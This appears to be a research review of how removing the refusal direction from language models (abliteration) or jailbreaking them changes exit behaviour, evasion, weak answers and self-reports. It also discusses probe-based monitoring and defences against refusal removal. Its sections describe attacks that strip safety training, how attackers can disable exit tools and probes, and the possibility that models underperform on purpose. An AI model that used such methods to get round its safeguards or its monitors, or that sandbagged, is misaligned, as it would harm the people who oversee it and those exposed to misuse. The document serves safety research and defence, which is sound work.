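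Even raw rates can mislead when the model leaves by calling a tool, because it can start its reply with a refusal or a tool call but not both. Suppose it starts a refusal 90 per cent of the time, calls the exit tool 5 per cent of the time and starts to comply 5 per cent of the time. If an edit eliminates refusals and changes nothing else, the model will leave 50 per cent of the time. Reporting the odds of leaving against complying would show that the edit hasn't made the model favour leaving over complying, since they are 1 to 1 both before and after.

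If ablating the refusal direction lowered exits under all three methods, and ablating control directions did not, refusal and exit would very likely share part of their representation. If ablating the harmfulness direction was the only ablation that lowered both refusals and exits, they would instead share an upstream cause. The effect might also appear under only one method, most likely the exit tool, because a model can use it in place of a refusal.

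## Whether removing refusal moves it into other behaviour

Three hypotheses predict different effects of removing refusal on a model's raw exit rate, which is the share of conversations it leaves, whether or not it refuses. Under displacement, the rate rises because the model leaves conversations instead of refusing. Under unmasking, the rate stays the same, but the exits now occur in conversations where the model complied, revealing a tendency to leave that its refusals had hidden. Under shared loss, the rate falls because removing refusal also removes something that exit depends on.

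| Hypothesis | Raw exit rate | Exits without refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Rises | Rise |
| Unmasking | Unchanged | Rise |
| Shared loss | Falls | Rise or fall |

Exits without refusal can rise under all three hypotheses, even under shared loss if refusals fall faster than exits, so a rise alone doesn't show which hypothesis is correct. Most of the published evidence uses this measure.

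### Exit in refusal-ablated models

Ensign and colleagues tested three refusal-ablated versions of Qwen 3 8B published by others. The edited models refused less often on BailBench than the original. Their estimated rate of exits without refusal was as high as 31 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for the original. The researchers calculated this rate by multiplying, for each prompt, the chance that the model does not refuse by the chance that it leaves.

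Exits rose only when the model could leave by calling a tool or writing a set phrase. With the inserted question, exits fell in two of the three edited models.

Ensign and colleagues suggest that many of the prompts used to find a refusal direction would also make a model leave, so ablating the direction would remove some exit behaviour too. They add that the edit may be narrow enough to have less effect on the exit tool and the set exit phrase, which the system prompt describes.

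This could explain the fall, even if the model represents exit and refusal separately. To test this, researchers could ablate a refusal direction built from groups balanced for exit, as in the four-group design described earlier. But it doesn't explain the rise under the other two methods, because a weaker version of the same effect would still reduce exit.

All three edited models were also made from Qwen 3 8B. Ensign and colleagues note in a post about the study that the results may be a quirk of that model, and that one of the edited models had further training after the edit.

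The researchers also interviewed refusal-ablated models about hypothetical situations. The models tended to describe themselves as tools for providing information and to defer to the user's autonomy. One supported both the user's plan and the victim's right to safety. A model with this outlook would have little reason to leave, which fits the fall in exits under the inserted question. However, the paper reports no matching interviews with the original model, and models can make up justifications for behaviour that an intervention caused.

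### Why the estimate can rise without more exits

This estimate can rise by as much as the reported amount even if a model leaves just as often. If the probability of leaving stays at 0.30 while the probability of refusing falls from 0.95 to 0.05, the estimate rises from 1.5 per cent (0.05 × 0.30) to 28.5 per cent (0.95 × 0.30). The reported rise from 3 to 31 per cent therefore doesn't prove displacement.

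But the raw exit rate must be at least as high as the estimate, because the estimate is the raw rate multiplied by a probability. A model with an estimate of 31 per cent must therefore leave at least 31 per cent of the time. If the raw rate hadn't changed, the original Qwen 3 8B must also have left at least that often under the same exit method. The median for open-weight models on BailBench was 3.9 per cent. Exit rates vary so much between models and methods that the original could have reached 31 per cent, but that would be unusual, so the raw rate probably rose.

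For the edited models, the paper plots only the estimate and the refusal rate. Ensign and colleagues have released their code and outputs, so comparing the raw exit rates directly should not require a new experiment.

### Leaving in place of a reply

Even a higher raw rate wouldn't establish displacement when the model leaves by tool or set phrase, because leaving then competes with refusing for the start of the reply. A made-up example shows that this competition alone could produce the reported figures:

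| | Refuses | Complies | Leaves | Estimate of no-refusal exits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 65% | 24% | 11% | 3% |
| After the edit | 0% | 69% | 31% | 31% |

Before the edit, the model would refuse 73 per cent of the time if it had no way to leave (65 out of 89), so the estimate is 0.27 × 0.11, or 3 per cent. The edit eliminates refusals and keeps the ratio of complying to leaving at 24 to 11, so the raw exit rate nearly triples and the estimate rises from 3 to 31 per cent, as in the experiment.

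Competition between refusing and leaving would also explain why leaving rose only with the tool and the set phrase. The inserted question comes after the reply, so the model can refuse and still leave. If this explanation is right, the result is closer to unmasking than to displacement, because the odds of leaving rather than complying have not risen. Displacement would raise those odds, and shared loss would lower them.

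Some evidence suggests that refusal competes with other outputs inside a model. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, studied models that answer by naming one of several options. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the attention heads that carry the chosen answer made refusal somewhat more likely again, while removing random heads had little effect. The recovery was weaker in Qwen 3 8B. This is the reverse of the exit experiment, since refusal increased when the researchers weakened another kind of answer.

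A tool call can also replace a refusal in an unedited model. Ensign and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 7B a random-word tool, and the model's reasoning cited content policies as a reason to call it. The tool offered no way to leave the conversation, and the model could still have refused in words.

A refusal-ablated model could use an exit tool in the same way. If ablation removes the usual path to a written refusal but leaves an earlier decision to decline, the model may act on that decision through whatever tool it has. Refusal would then have moved into other behaviour, but the model would not necessarily prefer to leave. Giving the edited models the random-word tool would help to distinguish a preference for leaving from the use of any available tool. If they called it much more often than the original model did, the rise in exits might have little to do with leaving. If only exits rose, the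 effect would be more specific to leaving.

### The fall under the inserted question

Changes in refusal can't easily explain a fall in exits. When a model almost never refuses, the estimate is nearly equal to its raw exit rate. For example, if the original model's estimate is 3 per cent, its raw exit rate is at least 3 per cent. If the edited model never refuses and its estimate is 2 per cent, its raw exit rate is also 2 per cent, so the raw rate must have fallen. The argument is weaker if the edited model still refuses some prompts, because its exits may occur mostly on those prompts.

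The fall in exits therefore most naturally suggests that the edit removed something refusal and exit share, but the inserted question has its own confounder. It comes after the model's reply, which the edit changes. The original model has usually just refused, while the edited one has often just complied. Models often left after GPT-4's stock refusal, so reading a refusal may itself make a model more likely to leave. If so, removing refusals will reduce exits even if the edit hasn't changed anything that exit depends on.

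Researchers could separate these effects by giving both models the same conversations, some containing a refusal and others a compliant answer, and then asking each model to choose between leaving and continuing. If the edited model left less often after identical replies, the edit itself must have reduced its tendency to leave. If the models differed only when each had written its own replies, the difference in those replies would be the better explanation.

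Epifantsev and colleagues found that removing the refusal direction left their models' choice among lettered answers essentially unchanged. The inserted question also asks for one of a few fixed symbols, so ablation may have little direct effect on that choice, which is a small reason to suspect the text. But their questions tested knowledge, and a choice to leave could depend on the refusal direction even though a factual answer doesn't.

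### Exit in jailbroken models

Jailbreaks reduce refusal without changing the model's weights. Ensign and colleagues started conversations with a jailbreak and a compliant response, then added a BailBench prompt. In Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, the estimated rate of no-refusal exits reached 34 per cent, compared with 0 to 2 per cent without a jailbreak.

The same arithmetic affects these figures. In addition, jailbreaks and encouragement to ignore rules are among the things that make models leave, so a jailbroken model may leave because of the jailbreak, not because it has lost the ability to refuse. The results give some support to this, since only some jailbreaks reduced refusals but many raised the estimate. If a jailbreak doesn't reduce refusals, a higher estimate can only come from more exits, which lost refusals can't have caused.

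The pattern across exit methods also differed from that in the refusal-ablated models. With all but one jailbreak, Qwen 2.5 7B seldom used the tool or the set phrase, so most of its additional exits came through the inserted question. If losing refusal caused the additional exits in both experiments, one might expect exits to increase under the same methods. The comparison is imperfect because the refusal-ablated models were all versions of a different model, Qwen 3 8B.

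A simple control would be to follow each jailbreak with harmless prompts. The model has no reason to refuse these, so a high exit rate would show that the jailbreak itself makes it leave.

### Adding an exit to a model that can refuse

If leaving can replace refusing, giving a model an exit might make it refuse less firmly, even if its ability to refuse hasn't been removed. Kuber Mehta tested this in *AI Can Hang Up Now It Still Takes the Abuse*, using 208 conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model had a tool for ending the conversation in 96 of them and no such tool in the other 112. The user followed a script of five to eight messages and didn't back down, whatever the model replied.

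Another instance of Sonnet 4.6 rated each transcript without being told which condition it came from. It used several scales from 1 to 5, including appeasement and firmness, meaning how strongly the model held its boundaries. The table shows the difference the tool made in five of the eight situations.

| What the user does | Conversations the model ended | Change in firmness | Change in appeasement |
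|---|---|---|---|
| Asks to end the chat | 12 of 12 | −1.42 | −0.25 |
| Persists with harmful requests | 8 of 16 | +0.06 | +0.44 |
| Abuses the model | 0 of 16 | −0.04 | +0.47 |
| Sends endless pointless messages | 2 of 8 | +0.13 | +0.38 |
| Expresses serious distress | 0 of 8 | 0.00 | −0.13 |

The large fall in firmness occurred where users asked the model to end the chat. Without the tool, the model usually had to say that it couldn't, whereas the tool let it do as they asked. Mehta interprets the fall as firmness moving from words into the act of leaving, as if the model had a limited budget of it. But leaving was what the users wanted, so the model had gained the ability to comply rather than moved a refusal into another behaviour.

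Firmness hardly changed under persistent harmful requests, which are the better test. The model ended half of these conversations, typically after several refusals, so it seems to have used exit in addition to refusal rather than in place of it. However, the system prompt told the model to leave only as a last resort after redirection had failed, so this order may reflect the instruction. The sample was also too small to rule out a modest change in firmness. The 95 per cent interval for appeasement in these conversations is 0.06 to 0.88, and the interval for firmness could be similarly wide.

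The results also bear on the estimate of no-refusal exits, which assumes that models refuse equally often with and without an exit. The flat firmness score weakly supports this assumption for harmful requests, at least in this one model, but it measures how the model refused over a whole conversation, not how often.

In two of the 16 conversations with persistent harmful requests and an exit tool, the model gave out harmful information and never left, so exit didn't serve as a backup when refusal failed. Mehta argues that the model had judged the request acceptable at the start and so had no reason to use the tool. If so, these cases are weak evidence about refusal-ablated models, which may still recognise harm and therefore still have the signal that could make them leave.

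### Evasion, warnings and weak answers

After refusal is removed, a model could also dodge the question, add warnings or do poor work instead. A count of refusals would not include any of these.

Khindkar and Povarova provide the most direct evidence on evasion. They compared Gemma 2 9B's replies to 20 harmful requests before and after switching off the features most associated with refusing harm, using a language model to sort the replies into formal refusals, deflections and neither.

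| Layer of the intervention | Formal refusal | Deflection | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 9 | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| 20 | 70% | 5% | 25% |
| 31 | 75% | 15% | 10% |

Only one of the six replies that stopped being formal refusals at layer 20 became a deflection, compared with three of five at layer 31. The model sometimes stopped saying that it couldn't help and instead warned, in the third person, that the request was dangerous. Other replies discussed legality and risk without providing the harmful content.

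Incomplete removal of refusal is at least as likely an explanation as displacement into evasion. The intervention left most formal refusals in place, so the model could evidently still refuse. Many of the features at layer 31 concern apologies and warnings, and switching them off may have changed the wording of a refusal that was already determined. The warnings are not necessarily new either, because refusals often contain one, and it may remain when the rest of the refusal disappears. With so few replies, the differences between layers are also uncertain.

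Poor work is harder to detect because a weak answer can have many causes. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) suppressed a small set of neurons involved in refusal in eight Llama and Qwen models. On 100 harmful requests, refusals fell by an average of 54 percentage points in the Llama models and 67 in the Qwen models. A separate measure of how far the replies complied improved by only 6 per cent on average in Llama, compared with 31 per cent in Qwen.

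The gap in Llama suggests that many replies no longer counted as refusals but still gave the user little harmful help. The paper describes the replies as coherent and useful, which is evidence against general damage to the models. The replies could still have been evasive or full of warnings, or the models may have lacked the relevant knowledge. The averages can't distinguish between these explanations, and none requires the models to have done poor work on purpose.

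There seems to be no published test of whether refusal-ablated models deliberately do worse on harmful tasks. Such a test could compare harmful and harmless tasks of similar difficulty. Worse results on the harmful tasks wouldn't be enough to show intent, because safety training may have weakened the model's ability to produce harmful text. Orgad and colleagues found that this ability depends partly on a small, distinct set of weights. Researchers would therefore also need a version of the model trained to comply. If the refusal-ablated model did worse than this version only on harmful tasks, and its reasoning showed that it was holding back, it would be reasonable to conclude that it was doing worse deliberately.

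### Compensation inside the network

When researchers remove one part of a language model, other parts can take over, which makes it more plausible that removing refusal moves it into other behaviour. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers ablated one attention layer during factual recall, another layer compensated. The models developed this ability without dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network.

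*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) gives a more detailed case. It tested GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, on completing a sentence with the right person's name, and removed the attention heads that normally supply the name. A group of backup heads roughly tripled its contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68, and the correct name's lead over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. When the researchers prevented the backup heads from responding, the recovery failed, so the backup heads had caused it.

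Compensation is usually incomplete, however. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) ablated individual heads in several models and found that many later heads show imperfect self-repair. If a head normally adds 2 to the score of the right answer and removing it lowers the score by only 0.5, the rest of the network has made up the other 1.5.

According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), earlier research attributed part of this repair to LayerNorm, a step that rescales activations, so some of it may not involve a backup. Suppose an activation's first coordinate is refusal, its second is exit, and the model rescales every activation to length one. The activation (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). If researchers ablate refusal before this rescaling, (0, 4) becomes (0, 1), so the exit score rises from 0.8 to 1 even though no other part of the model has responded to the loss. In a real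 model the effect would usually be much smaller. If the refusal direction held 10 per cent of an activation's squared length, removing it would enlarge everything else by about 5 per cent.

The size of the ablation matters as well. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* treats each deletion as a dose and compares setting a component to zero with setting it to its average over a dataset. The two can deliver very different doses, some of them outside the model's normal range. What looks like compensation could therefore depend on how far the researcher has pushed the activation. Removing the refusal direction in stages would help to check this:

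h′ = h − λ(r̂·h)r̂

Setting λ = 0 leaves the model unchanged, and λ = 1 is full ablation. If exits increased only at full ablation, when other behaviour had also become erratic, general disruption would be a likely cause. If exits increased steadily as refusals declined, exit could be a backup for refusal, or the two could be competing to determine the reply.

Models can also recover later in an answer, when their own earlier text is part of the input. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models towards irrelevant topics while the models answered ordinary questions. Llama 3.3 70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8 per cent of trials, even though the steering continued. Four smaller models did so in less than 1 per cent. Without steering, no model restarted in 7,892 trials.

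Much of this recovery seems to be a reaction to the text already in the answer. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model an answer that had already gone off topic, it corrected itself in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases. Similarly, a refusal-ablated model might begin to comply, recognise from its own words that the answer is harmful, and then add a warning or leave the conversation. Measuring only the first few words of a reply would miss this. The experiment did not involve refusal, though, and an off-topic answer may be easier to notice than a harmful one.

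In GPT-2, the backup heads supplied a name, just as the heads they replaced had done. The closest equivalent for refusal would be another way of refusing. Candidates include the additional refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found and the mechanism that lets Llama 2's system prompt restore refusals after ablation. Exit is a different output and often occurs in different situations, so the research on compensation gives less reason to expect refusal to move into exit.

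The method used in GPT-2 could directly test whether exit compensates for lost refusal. Researchers would first check whether ablating refusal increases activation along a validated exit direction when the preceding conversation is the same. They would then hold that activation at its original level in the edited model. If this removed the additional exits, and doing the same with a random direction did not, exit would be compensating for lost refusal. If exits remained high even though that activation had never risen, competition for the reply would be a better explanation.

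## What this means for attacks that remove safety training

Whether exit or harm recognition can make up for a lost refusal depends partly on who runs the model. An attacker who has downloaded the weights can edit refusal out and also controls the software around the model, including the system prompt, the tools and what happens to the output. An attacker who can only send prompts to a hosted model controls none of this and has to persuade the model not to refuse. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), who compare defences against refusal removal in *INSEP*, point out that a hosting company can filter requests, monitor use and revoke access. Someone with the weights can work on removing the safeguards offline for as long as they like.

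Some cases fall in between. A developer who builds an app on a hosted model writes the system prompt and chooses the tools but can't edit the weights. A company may also offer the public a model without refusal. Its users only send prompts, but the operator doesn't want to stop them, and a safeguard outside the weights works only if the person who could switch it off wants it on.

### Exit as a backstop

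A model exits a conversation by writing a tool call or a set phrase, which a separate program reads and then ends the chat. Anyone who runs the weights can leave the tool out, or keep it and ignore the calls. The second option resembles the experiments by Ensign and colleagues, in which the exit tool had no effect. So even if the rise in exits after refusal removal is real displacement, it offers little protection against this attacker. At most it would inconvenience people who use an edited model in someone else's software, and they could usually start a new conversation.

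Harm-avoidance would be harder to switch off, because a model doesn't need a special tool to choose the harmless action. But the attacker can see that his agent isn't doing what he wants, and can edit or train it further.

An exit attempt is more useful on a hosted service. If a jailbroken model starts to help with something harmful and also tries to leave, the company could treat the attempt as a warning and look more closely. Such attempts may be a detectable signal, since the estimated rate of exits without a refusal rose to as much as 34 per cent under jailbreaks.

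The signal's usefulness depends on how often the model tries to leave ordinary conversations. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations contain a successful jailbreak, and the model tries to leave 34 of those. The table shows the results for different exit rates in the other 99,900 conversations. The lowest and highest rates are the ends of Ensign and colleagues' corrected range for real conversations.

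| Exit rate in ordinary conversations | False alarms | Share of alarms that are jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 60 | 36% |
| 1% | 999 | 3% |
| 7% | 6,993 | 0.5% |

A small team could check every alarm at the low end, but at the high end only about one alarm in 200 would be a jailbreak. Counting only exits from conversations where the model had complied would remove some false alarms. The true figures could also be worse, because 34 per cent was the best result for any jailbreak.

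The exit method also affects the error rate. Ensign and colleagues rate the tool and the set phrase as producing few false exits, unlike the inserted question. However, a model may forget about the tool or phrase over a long conversation, and a persistent attacker is likely to have long conversations. The inserted question appears after every reply, which takes substantial computation. It also lets the operator read the probability that the model assigns to leaving and use it to set the alarm's sensitivity.

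False alarms would affect some users more than others. Models also leave some harmless role-play and emotional conversations, so an alarm that sends transcripts to a reviewer would expose some people's private troubles. A silent alarm would at least avoid the complaints Bing Chat drew by ending too many conversations.

The alarm would also miss attacks that make a request seem acceptable, because the model would then have no reason to leave. This may have happened in two of Mehta's conversations with Claude. No published study appears to have tested exit as a misuse alarm, so its hit rate and false-alarm rate on a real service are unknown.

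### Harm recognition as a monitor

A company can use a probe to read a model's recognition of harm from its activations, without waiting for the model to act on it. This takes little extra compute because the model already computes the activations. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper from Google, recent research has turned probes from a diagnostic technique into safety monitors that often work earlier and more efficiently than classifiers that read the text. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) reports that AI agents increasingly rely on such monitors, which can flag a malicious request before the agent acts. The monitor in that paper temporarily adds an instruction after the user's message, reads the activations, and then removes the instruction so that it doesn't affect the conversation.

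*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained simple probes on synthetic conversations to flag situations where a mistake could seriously harm the user. On realistic data unlike the training set, their average AUC was above 0.91, comparable to that of medium-sized language models used as monitors. The paper recommends probes as a first filter that passes suspicious conversations to a check that takes more compute. Many of those conversations would still be innocent. If a probe caught 90 of the 100 jailbreaks in the example above and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the other conversations, only about 2 per cent of those it flagged would be jailbreaks.

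A monitor for refusal-ablated models would have to work without the refusal direction. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) suggests this may be possible. It tested attacks that write the start of the model's reply so that the model seems to have already agreed. A probe on the first few tokens the model itself generated detected harmful replies in seven models with AUCs of 0.968 to 1.000, and stopping the flagged replies blocked all the attacks tested. The probe's direction was only weakly related to the refusal direction, even in Gemma 2, where the cosine was 0.112. Ablating refusal would therefore remove very little of the probe's direction at that point, though it could still change what later layers compute.

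*An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) gives direct evidence that ablation leaves much of the difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests in place. In three ordinary chat models, 62 to 74 per cent of the distance between the average final activations on the two kinds of request remained after ablation. The distance between averages doesn't show how much the two groups overlap, so an operator would need to test the monitor on the edited model.

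None of this stops attackers who run the model themselves. They have no reason to install the probe, which is a separate program, and they could remove it if a developer built it into the model. The probe could help a company that runs a refusal-ablated model for a legitimate purpose, such as security research, and wants to know when staff use it for something else. But the ablation may have damaged the representations the probe reads, as it damaged moral judgement in one of the three models that Reblitz-Richardson tested.

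A hosting company could raise an alarm only when the probe flags a conversation and the model also tries to leave it. How much this would help depends on whether exit and the probe draw on the same representation. Suppose the probe flags 5 per cent of the 99,900 ordinary conversations and the model tries to leave 1 per cent. If the two errors are independent, requiring both signals would reduce false alarms from 999 for exit alone to about 50 (0.05 per cent). But if the model leaves ordinary conversations because it mistakes them for harmful ones, a probe that reads harm recognition will probably flag them too, and in the worst case all 999 false alarms would remain.

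### What else removal changes

People who publish refusal-ablated models often say the edit removes refusals and changes nothing else. Fafuła's July 2026 betting study is the most detailed test of that claim. Each model played the research director of an investment fund and bet weekly for 18 weeks on whether 60 Warsaw stocks would rise or fall. The original and edited versions read identical briefings, and the originals never refused.

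| Change in the edited model | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen 3 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Bets on a rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Average stated confidence (0 to 1) | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Words of doubt per 100 words of self-criticism | 3.68 → 2.73 | 3.46 → 1.29 |
| Bets limited to one week | −0.2 points | −42.0 points |

A rising market doesn't explain the optimism, because both versions saw the same market and the gap also appeared in weeks when prices fell. Better forecasting by the edited models doesn't explain it either, since no version showed any forecasting skill. Confidence changed in opposite directions, but Gemma's average fell by less than one hundredth of the scale. The share of its bets with a stated confidence of 0.60 or less did rise from 16 to 30 per cent, but Fafuła chose that cut-off after seeing the data.

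It is less clear that losing refusal caused these changes. Fafuła didn't test models with a random direction ablated, so any edit of similar size might have had similar effects. Both edited models came from one publisher, which hasn't disclosed its exact procedure. The edited Gemma also came with an outdated chat template that garbled the system prompt, so Fafuła had to discard a full run and repeat it with the correct template. Anyone who compares a downloaded edited model with its original could mistake a packaging error like this for an effect of removing refusal.

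Removing refusal can also change what models say about themselves. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) steered Gemma 3 27B along a direction for a concept, such as bread, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The original model said yes in 10.8 per cent of trials with an injection and never in trials without one. After ablation of the refusal direction, it said yes in 63.8 per cent of trials with an injection and 7.3 per cent of those without. The share of injection trials in which it both detected and correctly named the concept rose from 4.6 to 24.1 per cent. Four other models gave similar results.

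The researchers had suspected that safety training teaches models to deny having thoughts, and that this denial hides an ability to detect the injection. The figures fit that account. A standard measure of how well someone tells signal from noise is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. After ablation, d′ is about 1.8. It can't be calculated for the original model because a false-alarm rate of exactly zero has no z value, but if the true rate were 0.1 per cent, d′ would also be about 1.8. The edit may therefore have made the model readier to say yes without making it any better at detecting injections. This would be unmasking in a behaviour that has nothing to do with harm.

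The result also makes it harder to interpret interviews with edited models. If a refusal-ablated model reports wanting to leave a conversation, the edit may have created that preference, or it may only have stopped the model from denying that it has preferences.

One experimenter had two copies of Gemma 4 31B talk to each other for up to 50 turns, then repeated this with a version edited to no longer refuse. A simple classifier could usually distinguish the two sets of transcripts, especially when the opening prompt invited the models to scheme or cause harm. After a neutral opening, both versions drifted into similar farewells. The result was inconclusive because the experimenter couldn't tell whether the differences came from the loss of refusal or from other effects of the edit.

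### Training fuller refusals

If attackers can switch off exit and ignore a monitor, developers of open models need refusals that are harder to remove. Abu Shairah and colleagues reasoned that ordinary refusals are easy to remove because they are short and nearly identical, which concentrates the refusal signal in one direction. They trained models to refuse in three parts: a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and a brief ethical reason. When asked how to fake an email address for a phishing attack, for example, a trained model explains what email spoofing is, declines to give techniques, and then says why phishing is wrong.

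GPT-4o wrote such answers to 4,289 harmful prompts. The researchers added 5,711 ordinary instructions with helpful answers to keep the models useful, and fine-tuned three small models on the combined set. They then removed the refusal direction from each model, choosing the one whose removal reduced refusal most while keeping at least 70 per cent of replies coherent.

| Model | Refusal after removal, original | Refusal after removal, trained | Coherent replies after removal, trained | Knowledge score, original → trained and edited |
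|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.7% | 92.7% | 89.1% | 47.5 → 41.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 15.1% | 90.9% | 98.7% | 65.6 → 64.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% | 96.2% | 60.9 → 54.4 |

The training lowered knowledge scores by at most 1.3 points. Most of the loss in Llama and the smaller Qwen came when the researchers removed the refusal direction. A defender would want this, because the attacker ends up with a worse model.

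The refusal figures are probably somewhat too high. The judge classified replies as safe or unsafe, so it could count an incoherent reply, or one that gave only the neutral overview, as a refusal. A second safety classifier put the rates at 89 to 95 per cent, but it can make the same mistake. But the gap between the trained and original models is far too large for such errors to explain.

It is less clear why the defence works. Abu Shairah and colleagues argue that the trained models can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones because the two stay further apart after the edit. This is true proportionally, since 82 to 90 per cent of the distance remained. But the absolute distance after the edit was larger in the original Llama (83), which refused a fifth of the requests, than in the trained version (61), which refused almost all of them. The amount of separation therefore can't be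 the whole explanation. Refusal may have moved to a later point in the reply, after the overview, where a direction taken from the end of the prompt captures less of it.

There seems to be no independent test of the defence. Brugere and colleagues compared seven defences in November 2026 but didn't include this one in their experiments. They note that its own paper tested it against one attack and didn't compare it with other defences. Their results for other defences are a reason for caution, because every defence except their own did worse than no defence at all on at least one of eight models, on a score that combined harm with answer quality.

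Their method, INSEP, trains a model so that harmful and harmless requests overlap along the refusal direction, while its replies stay the same. If an attacker then computes a direction by subtracting the model's average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones, removing that direction has little effect. After the standard removal attack, Qwen 2.5 7B had an average harm score of 0.05 with INSEP and 0.80 without it. The researchers didn't test an attacker who optimises a new direction on the defended model. When they fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmful examples, INSEP barely helped, with a harm score of 0.72 compared with 0.73 without a defence.

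INSEP may also conflict with monitoring. If a defence makes harmful requests look harmless along one direction, a probe that relies on that direction could miss them. The model still refuses harmful requests, so it must still distinguish them somehow, and a new probe might find the difference elsewhere. A developer who publishes the weights and also hosts the model would have to check both the defence and the probe.

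Other defences have similar limits. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) plants a false signal for the attacker to remove, but reports that attackers who keep re-estimating the direction remain a challenge for every defence it evaluated. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) disguises the refusal signal, but this reduced performance more in some models than in others. Accuracy on maths problems fell from 70 to 69 per cent in Llama 3 8B and from 56 to 34 per cent in Gemma 2 9B. The method is useful only before the weights are first released, as Truong notes, because an attacker who has an unprotected copy can edit that one instead, and the same limit applies to fuller refusals.

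*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared five pairs of older and newer model releases and found that refusal was not uniformly harder to remove from the newer ones.

### What an evaluation should measure

Evaluations of refusal removal often report one number, usually the share of replies that are harmful or that count as refusals. Suppose two edited models each comply with 60 per cent of harmful requests, but the first refuses the rest while the second leaves those conversations. Both would score 40 per cent safe. Without an exit tool, however, the first should still refuse about as often, while the second may comply with everything. An evaluation should therefore report the raw rates of refusal, exit and harmful action separately, before and after the edit, and repeat the test with the exit tool removed.

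A low rate of harmful replies also needs explaining, because broken and evasive answers count as harmless. When Brugere and colleagues applied Truong's method to Qwen 2.5 7B, the harm score was at most 0.12 under any attack, but only 54 per cent of the replies were coherent. They found this by asking a judge whether each reply refused, was well formed and tried to answer the question. They then combined harm, answer quality and knowledge into one score, which is convenient for ranking defences but can't show whether one safety behaviour has replaced another.

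For refusal, the evaluation should include harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would score well. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) gave each model 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts and reported the two rates separately. It also checked its automated judges against two people, who agreed with each other on 195 of 200 replies. Counting stock phrases is a poor substitute for a judge, since Young found that the two methods' rates differed by an average of seven percentage points per model.

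For exit, the evaluation should report each method separately and include ordinary conversations to measure false exits. It should also directly count how often the model complies and then leaves, and separately record when it leaves without replying.

To test for harmful action, the evaluation should give the model a task with both a harmful and a harmless way to proceed, and record which one it takes. It should count failed attempts at harm separately. If an agent tries to delete a user's files but gets the command wrong, a count of deleted files would wrongly suggest that it had avoided harm.

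All three rates may change as a conversation goes on. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that three open models gave safe responses 85 to 100 per cent of the time on the first turn, but these results didn't reliably predict their later behaviour. BailBench uses single-message prompts, so it wouldn't measure such changes. Reporting the turn on which a model first complies, leaves or takes a harmful action would show whether an exit came early enough to prevent harm.
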